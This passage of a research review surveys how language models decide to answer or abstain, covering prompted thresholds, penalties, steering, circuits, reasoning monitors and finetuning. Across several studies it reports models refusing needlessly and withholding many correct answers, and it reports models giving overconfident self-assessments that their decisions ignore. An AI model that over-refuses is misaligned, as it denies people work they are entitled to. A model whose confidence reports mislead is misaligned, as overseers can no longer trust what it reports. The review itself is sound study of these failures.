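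But a poor result from one gate does not show the best that gates can do. Baidya reports only one setting of the thresholds, and a different setting or better signals could give a better result. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), which Baidya cites, shows how much the signal matters. Gates that rely on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's output is, can release wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Adding a probe generally improved the gates for four unmodified models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

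Joren and colleagues also improved a gate by adding a judgement of whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer. A separate model made this judgement, and a small trained classifier combined it with the answering model's own confidence. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, the share of released answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. When they finetuned Mistral 3 to abstain, it could decline more often but gave fewer correct answers.

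A plain instruction to abstain can work much better than it did in Baidya's pipelines when the evidence is absent. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three unmodified models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions, so their abstention recall was at least 97%.

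The same instruction failed when Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer. The models then answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Checking against the model's answer from memory reduced the rate to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. Under this instruction, the models judge only whether the passages are sufficient, so a fluent false passage can pass.

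A three-way gate can also work well without changing the answering model's weights. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a probe to sort retrieval questions into three classes and reaches a macro F1 of 0.829 on its own data. Its third class is conflict rather than a need to ask, so the score is not directly comparable with Baidya's.

Training did have a clear advantage in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), which tested whether models could tell when a question needed clarification after retrieval. Two small Granite models with low-rank adapters reached 99% and 100% accuracy, while the best prompted model, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, reached 82.1%. This result supports the weak form of the case for training. GPT-OSS-120B's score is far above Baidya's supposed ceiling, although the task and data differ.

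Finetuned abstention can also transfer poorly to new settings. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers from either the retrieved documents or the model's own knowledge, tested three models that other researchers had finetuned to abstain. These models attempted fewer questions and abstained more, along the same trade-off as other models. Abstain-R1 3B scored 44.9%, while its baseline model scored 49.1%. Its developers had trained it without retrieved passages, so the result measures transfer to a new setting rather than performance on its original task.

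## Experiments that state the rule in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest way to influence the decision. It can change how often a model abstains, which questions it declines and how it responds to the stakes.

Moon separated these effects in 12 checkpoints, three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The three checkpoints were the version saved after supervised finetuning, the version saved after further training on preferences between replies, and the released version. The 1,000 test questions were short and factual. Half came from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Every question has a correct answer, so a model should abstain only if it is likely to get the answer wrong.

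### The threshold and the words around it

Moon's prompt used the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives credit for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon combined the thresholds with an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

| Average abstention rate | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
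| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. Abstention was much higher with any threshold than with none, so the models responded to the presence of a rule, but the number in the rule made almost no difference.

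The wording of the rule mattered more. Moon rephrased the 0.75 rule in three ways that left the best decisions unchanged, and average abstention was 10%, 24% and 35%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55%. The extra line in the main experiment both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon could not fully separate the two effects. But a request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that the extra line's effect came mostly from naming the option to abstain.

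The checkpoints also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions. Without the extra line, they declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, this happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, with a range of 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. A model that followed the rule and kept the same confidence in its answers would never do this. Moon notes that the stated threshold might have changed a model's confidence, and that noise could account for some of the reversals.

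With the extra line, such reversals affected at most 7.6% of questions, but only because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold, as if almost none of their answers had an even chance of being right. Moon's figures for a perfect selector imply that the models would have got about 47% of the questions right had they answered them all. With the line, they answered 7 to 9% of questions and got 81 to 84% of those right. That accuracy suggests they were not abstaining at random, but they withheld more than four-fifths of the correct answers they could have given.

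Moon also measured needless abstention without the extra line by comparing each model's abstentions with an equal number chosen by lowest P(True). On average, the models withheld 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than selection by P(True) would have. This result is fragile, because individual checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the average moved to 1.3 or 14.8 depending on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts. The overall scores are clearer, because at 0.75 and without the extra line, all 12 checkpoints scored below a system that always abstains.

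With the line, abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had almost no room to rise. That limit cannot explain why abstention fell without the line. Moon also tested four other models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the line, Mistral-7B, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Granite-3.3-8B abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, so they had plenty of room to rise, but the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 points.

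### Giving the model its probability of being correct

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it misjudges its own accuracy. Moon tested this explanation by stating the probability of a correct answer in the prompt. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model the answer it had given when told never to abstain, along with the probability that this answer was correct. Moon then stated the rule and asked the model to either give that answer or abstain.

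If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At 40% it should abstain in both cases, and at 95% it should answer in both. Let *P*(*c*, *t*) be the probability that the model chooses to give the answer when the stated probability is *c*% and the threshold is *t*. Moon's score for responsiveness is

$$E = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{60,70,80,85\}} d(c) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{20,40,95\}} d(c), \qquad d(c) = P(c, 0.5) - P(c, 0.9).$$

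The first average covers cases where the higher threshold should change the decision, and the second covers cases where it should not. Subtracting the second removes any general shift towards answering or abstaining. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model whose decisions don't depend on the threshold scores 0.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, because a model that switches gradually around the correct thresholds can score as low as 0.22, but the average was far below even that. Not knowing the probability is unlikely to explain OLMo 3's result, because its decisions depended heavily on the stated probability but barely changed with the threshold. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the stated probability.

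Some of the models could apply the rule in a simpler setting. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the two numbers, the average score rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when their own answer was present. Models that scored well on the probe did not always follow the rule on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each, and both are among the models whose abstention hardly rose with the threshold.

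### Frontier models and stated penalties

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 0.75 threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at 0.9. Withholding a correct answer also lowers a model's score, because the model misses the points that answer would have earned, but the score does not show how often this happened.

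Moon ran a similar test on the released versions of the four small models, using 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same set. These models also scored lower at both thresholds than they would have by always abstaining. Unlike the frontier models, none of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

The frontier models' response may depend on how the prompt expresses the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties instead of thresholds. Their framework, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level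 science) and the still harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

Abstention rates and the confidence that the models reported in words both stayed almost flat as the penalty grew. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

To see what the models lost by this, Wang and colleagues applied the best rule for each penalty to the models' reported confidence. This amounts to an external gate that requires no training. On HLE, the gate improved every model's score at penalties of 10 and above. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169.

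Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but do not act on it. The HLE figures support only the second claim. Depending on the model, only 12 to 62% of decisions matched what the reported confidence implied. But all ten models still scored below zero with the gate, so always abstaining would have been better. The reported confidence was so much too high that a model acting on it would still answer far too often. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, reported an average confidence of 0.91, with a mean gap of 0.84 between confidence and accuracy.

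RiskEval does not directly measure needless abstention, because it counts an abstention as a mistake if the model's reported confidence was above the threshold, whether or not the withheld answer would have been right. The models almost never abstained, so needless abstentions must have been rare.

### Announcing a payoff for abstaining

The credit for abstaining rose with the threshold in both Moon's main experiment and the test by Kalai and colleagues, but was always zero in RiskEval. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this credit separately in *I-CALM*. In the prompt, they told the model the payoffs for correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", asked for its confidence, and listed five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

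The prompt tells a model to add its best guess whenever it says "I don't know". The experimenters can then measure needless abstention directly by checking whether each guess was right. The main test used the 14,267 questions of PopQA.

With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering is worth 2*p* − 1 on average at a probability *p* of being right. If abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer only when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The results for GPT-5 mini can be set against that threshold:

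| Announced credit for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Coverage | Released answers that were right | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 58.9% | 63.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 59.1% | 62.4% | 84.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 60.5% | 62.1% | 89.7% |

Coverage was slightly higher in the last row than in the first, though it should have fallen from row to row. The released answers were accurate enough to score higher than abstaining every time only in the first row. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, offering a credit of 0.2 lowered coverage from 84.8% to 68.8%, but raising the credit to 0.8 lowered it by only another 4 points.

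Extreme payoffs also had odd effects. About 42% of released answers were wrong whether the announced penalty for an error was 1 point or 100. When the prompt offered 40 points for abstaining, abstaining was always the better choice, yet GPT-5 mini still released 68% of its correct answers.

The effect of a plainer instruction varied widely between models. When Zong and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. The full prompt with a credit of 0.4 raised these figures to 56%, 71% and 45%. For GPT-5 mini, switching from the plain instruction to the full prompt reduced the number of correct answers withheld per 100 questions from about 26 to 9, but increased the number of wrong answers given from 6 to 20. Under the scoring rule stated in the full prompt, the model would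 have earned about 34 points per 100 questions with that prompt, 45 with the plain instruction and 40 by always abstaining.

Zong and colleagues use a different summary score, which adds the share of errors withheld to the share of correct answers released and subtracts 1. Withholding answers at random gives zero. At equal coverage, they report an average improvement of 28.7% over ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence. The score rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

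On SimpleQA Verified, where the models could answer far fewer questions correctly, the prompt barely made GPT-5 mini's answers more reliable. The model declined about a quarter of the questions, but 87.1% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 87.3% when it had no instruction to abstain and answered everything.

### Robot instructions that call for abstention

Prompting has had its largest measured successes when the request itself is flawed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as robot planners. Each of its 6,069 instructions comes with a photograph and has something wrong with it. One asks the robot to put a keyboard inside a cup, and another asks it to move "the wooden block" when several are in view. The planner should refuse or ask for clarification, and the benchmark counts both as abstaining.

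With the default prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. The prompt may have contributed, because it asks for an action-oriented reply about how the robot would complete the task. On a subset of 1,000 tasks, Yeke and colleagues then added either a defensive prompt that presents abstention as a valid response, or a set of examples with one abstention for each kind of faulty instruction, or both.

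| Abstention rate | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT 5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Defensive prompt | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Without any new training, both models went from usually acting to usually abstaining. These gains are hard to reconcile with Baidya's argument that no signal at inference time can override a model's disposition to answer.

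However, the benchmark does not measure needless abstention. Every instruction calls for abstention, so a planner that refused every request would score 100%. The examples also cover the same eight kinds of fault as the test. To show that the prompts made the planners better at judging when to abstain, the experiment would have needed ordinary instructions that a robot can carry out. Moon's extra line also raised the abstention rate sharply, but it eliminated most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

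### How far the limit extends to larger models

Moon's results for two 32-billion-parameter models are mixed. Without the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 left OLMo 3.1 32B's abstention rate at 66% and lowered OLMo 2 32B's from 40% to 37%. With the line, neither rate moved by more than about a point. But without the line, OLMo 2 32B scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 smaller checkpoints did at a threshold of 0.75. It chose reasonably well which questions to answer, even though it did not adjust to the threshold. In three model families, the larger model also responded more to the probe.

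The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, as did the frontier models on SimpleQA. Wang and colleagues may have found flat results because they expressed the stakes only as a penalty, with no credit for abstaining. This would fit with GPT-5 mini responding to a small credit but not to a hundredfold penalty. But the models and questions also differ, and no experiment here compares the two framings across the same frontier models.

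Larger models also show some ability to abstain on the questions they are likely to get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and in every one the model abstained more often on questions it had earlier got wrong than on those it had got right. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 29.2% of the questions it had got wrong and 7.6% of those it had got right. Because it had got 91% of the questions right, about seven in ten of its abstentions were still on questions it had answered correctly.

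In these experiments, then, models can abstain without being trained to, and prompts readily change how often they do. Prompts are much less reliable at controlling which questions models decline or how models respond to the stakes. The evidence is strongest for open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Frontier models do better, but those that Kalai and colleagues tested still answered too often at high thresholds.

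## Measurements and interventions inside the model

A prompt can fail to make a model abstain on the right questions for two reasons. The model may lack the information that separates its good answers from its bad ones, which would also limit a trained policy. Or it may have that information but not use it, in which case a gate or a change to its hidden states could still work.

Probes can show whether a model's activations contain information that predicts its errors. But the model may not use that information when it decides whether to answer, ask or abstain. To show that it does, experimenters have to change the activations that carry the information and see whether the decision changes.

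### Confidence and abstention in four unmodified models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran both kinds of test without finetuning any model. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when allowed to. The findings therefore apply to models that abstain when a prompt allows it.

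In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer. The experimenters recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and recalibrated it using another 1,000 questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. Because GPT-4o could not abstain in the first phase, this confidence cannot have resulted from a decision to abstain.

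GPT-4o was still poor at choosing which questions to answer. It abstained on 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers and 34 fewer right ones.

The model's confidence seems to have been a better guide to which answers were right than its decisions were. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for this confidence, meaning a 90% chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is chance level). If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a gate that released the same share of answers as the model did, but chose those with the highest scores, would be right about 94% of the time. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper gives two very different AUROCs for Gemma's confidence, 0.81 and 0.62.

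### Steering Gemma's confidence

In the third phase, the experimenters changed Gemma's hidden states while it was running, a technique called activation steering. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred its answer only slightly. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction they could add to the hidden states on new questions to raise confidence, or subtract to lower it. They scaled it to at most 6% of the typical size of the hidden state.

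Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering, averaged over the middle layers where it worked best, gave these results:

| Per 100 questions | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Right answers | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Share of answers that were right | 59.2% | 53.7% |

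This is direct evidence against Baidya's argument from the disposition to answer, because steering changed none of Gemma's parameters and required fitting only a difference between two averages. But steering mostly changed how often Gemma answered. Going from the right-hand column to the left removes about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones, only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

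The experiment may not have isolated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they built the steering direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and used the same gap to measure the shift in confidence. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when this gap is negative. Both the direction and the measurement are therefore close to the decision. They used hidden states from the second phase because steering directions usually come from the setting where they will be applied. A direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would have tested more cleanly whether confidence causes abstention.

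### Two stages, and where a prompt can fail

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently, answer if it exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise choose an option described as seeking an oracle's advice. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined.

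Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a model of two stages. The language model first forms a confidence C, then applies a policy that compares it with a threshold T:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right),$$

where τ sets how gradual the switch is (it is not the payoff threshold of Terven and colleagues). The fitted versions also allow a model to lean towards abstaining and to give its confidence more or less weight than the threshold. GPT-4o leaned heavily towards abstaining. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46%, so it often withheld answers that the rule told it to give.

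On this account, a prompt can fail at the second stage even when the first works well. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, for example, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The experimenters then tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's response to thresholds therefore depends on a prompt selected to produce that response, which fits Moon's finding that wording matters more than the number. An external gate avoids this problem because it keeps the first stage and replaces the second.

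The first stage also has limits. At the last token before Gemma's answer, linear probes recovered much of the variation in both measures of confidence. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for the probability of the chosen answer. The hidden states contained Gemma's confidence but little further information about whether the answer was right. The confidence that models expressed in words was a poorer guide to correctness than the answer probabilities, yet it also independently predicted abstention in all four models, so a model can use a signal that is worse than another one it has.

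### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the decision to answer or abstain. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. They took the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

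A model's layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feedforward blocks, which process each position separately. Each of these components adds something to the margin. To find the ones that matter, the experimenters froze the model's weights and attached an adjustable gate to every component, which could scale its output down towards zero. They proceeded in three steps:

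1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed count as promoting abstention.
3. From the same starting point, they added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open count as promoting commitment, meaning a direct answer.

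The components found this way form the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote commitment tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the later components are too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones.

The labels are a little misleading, because when the experimenters removed the commitment components, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. These components contribute more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them eliminates much of the difference between the two. The mean AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the experimenters removed the same number of other components at random.

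Amplifying the components had much the same effect as steering did in Gemma. Without intervention, the models abstained on 32.0% of answerable questions and answered 29.6% of unanswerable ones. Moderately amplifying the abstention components changed these rates to 41.5% and 19.7%, and amplifying the commitment components changed them to 21.0% and 41.8%. The sum of the two error rates hardly changed in either case.

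Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, using half of the data for training. They compared it with eight other methods, including these four:

| Average over ten models | What the labelled questions were used for | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
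| The model's own margin | Nothing | 0.78 | 69% |
| Disagreement among sampled answers (semantic entropy) | Setting a threshold | 0.53 | 55% |
| Same-sized set of components outside the circuit | Training a classifier | 0.76 | 69% |
| HaMI, which uses full hidden states of selected tokens | Training a classifier | 0.84 | 79% |
| Circuit classifier | Finding the circuit and training a classifier | 0.86 | 81% |

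The classifier cut needless abstention from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. Its accuracy implies that it still let through about 25% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, so most of the improvement came from answering questions the models had wrongly declined.

The models thus contained information that their decisions did not fully use. The margin adds the contributions into one number, whereas a classifier can weigh each separately. A plain logistic regression on the same contributions achieved 10.6 of the 12.2 points of accuracy gained. The improvement over HaMI is much smaller, so the specific circuit may matter less than having labelled examples and access to the hidden states.

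These results concern only unanswerable questions. The study did not test whether the circuit can identify wrong answers to answerable questions, which is what most of the prompt experiments measured.

### Steering only when it seems needed

Uniform steering pushes the model in the same direction on every question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the push by question. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images, and kept its weights frozen. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set.

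The method finds the relevant features using multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. Some questions are unanswerable because they are paired with the wrong image, ask about absent objects, contain false premises or lack the correct option. Using only cases that the unsteered model handled correctly, the method selects the features that best separate the model's abstentions from its answers. While the model processes a new prompt, the method adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three commitment features. To limit needless abstention, a gate scales this change up when the abstention features are already active and down when they are not.

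On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, steering scored better than methods that reject answers after the fact, such as P(True) and semantic entropy. The score was a harmonic mean of performance on the two kinds of question, so a model could not do well by abstaining on everything. Hasanov and colleagues also tested a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse when the evidence was insufficient, but they emphasise steering's advantage over the rejection methods. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing between steering and rejection than between steering and prompting.

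The gains also depended on why a question was unanswerable. Steering helped most when the image or the options didn't match the question. When the right option was missing, rejecting answers with high uncertainty remained competitive with steering. In a text-only test with Qwen3.5-2B, features found on unanswerable mathematics problems worked best on other mathematics problems and less well on questions that combine facts from several passages. A single direction for abstention is therefore unlikely to cover every case.

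### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering, which gives a monitor many chances to intervene. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five such models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on SUM, a set of mathematics problems with unanswerable versions, often made by deleting a necessary fact. Although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the information was insufficient, most models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

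When the experimenters interrupted the runs that had ended without an answer and asked for one, more than half abstained correctly at some point. Repeated interruption gives a model many chances to say "I don't know", so this alone is weak evidence that it had recognised the flaw in the problem. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, but that request reveals the conclusion. Linear probes provide better evidence because they have to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, they did so with over 80% accuracy for most of the models.

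The resulting method checks the probe after each segment of reasoning. If the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable exceeds a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to stop and answer "I don't know" if any information is missing. It can also end the reasoning early.

| SUM | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before → after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before → after |
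|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The "before" figures come from a prompt that explicitly allows abstention, so for these models inference-time methods could improve on the prompt's performance. Accuracy on the answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, which puts a rough limit on the net loss from needless abstention.

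Liu and colleagues describe the method as working "without training", which is true of the reasoning model, but they trained the probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They also tried a trigger that needs no probe. They paused the model regularly, asked for its current answer, and intervened as soon as it replied "I don't know". With this trigger, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 53.1% of the unanswerable problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 41.6% and Qwen3-8B on 67.3%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 3.8, 2.9 and 0.7 points. For two of the three models, this trigger achieved most of the probe's gain without any training for the decision, but with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

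### Stopping rules based on the text

A monitor can also work from the reasoning text alone. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 102 phrases that signal missing information, such as "impossible to determine". They found the phrases by training classifiers on 800 pieces of reasoning to tell whether a school mathematics problem was answerable or unanswerable. Applying the monitor to a new model then requires only examples of that model's reasoning on answerable problems.

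They tested two rules that check the text every 250 tokens. One models the gaps between signal phrases and stops when the phrases arrive significantly faster than usual. The other, called Maxwise, divides the number of phrases so far by the length of the text. It records the highest value this ratio reaches on each answerable example, then sets a conformal threshold that at most 5% of new answerable problems should exceed, if they are exchangeable with the examples.

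Across 12 models and four sets of mathematics problems, Maxwise stopped on 49 to 75% of the unanswerable problems and on 3 to 6% of the answerable ones. The 49% figure comes from a dataset on which many models finish before the first check at 250 tokens. Two prompts that encouraged caution led models to abstain on at most 15% of the unanswerable problems. After stopping, a system could abstain or ask the user for the missing fact.

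Xie and colleagues also retested Liu and colleagues' probe. They set its threshold on GSM8K, the same school mathematics problems they used to calibrate their own rules. GSM-MC contains similar problems, while MiP and the mathematics questions from MMLU differ more from GSM8K.

| Stopped on answerable / unanswerable problems | GSM-MC | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B, probe | 3% / 64% | 31% / 88% | 31% / 98% |
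| DeepSeek-14B, Maxwise | 9% / 72% | 4% / 79% | 3% / 76% |
| Qwen3-14B, probe | 6% / 88% | 40% / 94% | 41% / 95% |
| Qwen3-14B, Maxwise | 4% / 88% | 6% / 83% | 6% / 86% |

On unfamiliar problems, the probe caught more of the unanswerable ones but also interrupted 31 to 41% of the answerable ones. MiP is a small set, but the result on MMLU is nearly the same. The probe may therefore do more harm on problems unlike those used to set it up than it did in Liu and colleagues' own tests.

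### Stopping when success becomes unlikely

A model may be heading for a wrong answer even when the problem is answerable. The rule from Davidov and colleagues, described earlier, stops the model when a correct answer looks too unlikely. They train the rule's probe at every token position to predict whether the final answer will be right, so nobody has to label the intermediate steps.

Accuracy at a 90% abstention rate doesn't show how many correct answers the rule withheld. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3 solves about 16 of 100 problems when it never abstains. With the rule, it answers 10 and gets about 6 right, so it loses about 10 correct answers. Qwen2.5 solves 43 without abstaining and about 9 with the rule, a loss of about 34. Most of Qwen2.5's loss comes from the high abstention rate, since even a perfect rule that allowed only 10 answers would withhold 33 correct ones. For Phi-3, a perfect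 rule would withhold about 6.

Stopping early can also cut off reasoning that would have recovered from a bad start, a risk that a gate on finished answers avoids. Davidov and colleagues show that a rule that waits until a fixed point can do better than theirs if enough of these recoveries happen before that point. But at an abstention rate of 90%, their rule saved 92 to 95% of the tokens that a system would save by rejecting problems before any reasoning began.

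## What models learn when the decision is trained

A model's hidden states can contain information about its errors that its decisions don't fully use. Training might teach the model to use that information, but it might also just make the model abstain more often, or improve its answers. Any of these would reduce the number of wrong answers.

Experimenters have to compare models that started from the same checkpoint to tell these effects apart. System cards for new models sometimes give the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers. But a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and several stages of training, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of training it to abstain.

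### Labels built from the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning, described earlier, is an early example of the supervised approach. An, Lou and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline in *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026). They label a question "known" if the model answered it correctly and "unknown" otherwise. The training target is the reference answer for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones.

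The labels are noisy because a single answer is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model guesses right one time in four, a quarter of the questions it guesses on will be labelled as known. A correct answer in an unexpected format may also count as wrong. Finetuning then trains the model to answer some questions and decline others, even though its hidden states barely distinguish them.

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, removes the ambiguous cases. They train a linear probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA to predict from the hidden state **x** whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and the distance of a question from that boundary is

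$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert},$$

where **w** and *b* are the probe's fitted weights. For finetuning, they keep only the 25% of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary. The side of the boundary determines whether the target is the reference answer or "I don't know". For the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, which is close to chance.

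The reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for abstaining on unknown ones. The training questions came from TriviaQA, not from Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries.

| Reliability score | TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain when uncertain | 48.8 | 63.2 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
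| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 75.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 77.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

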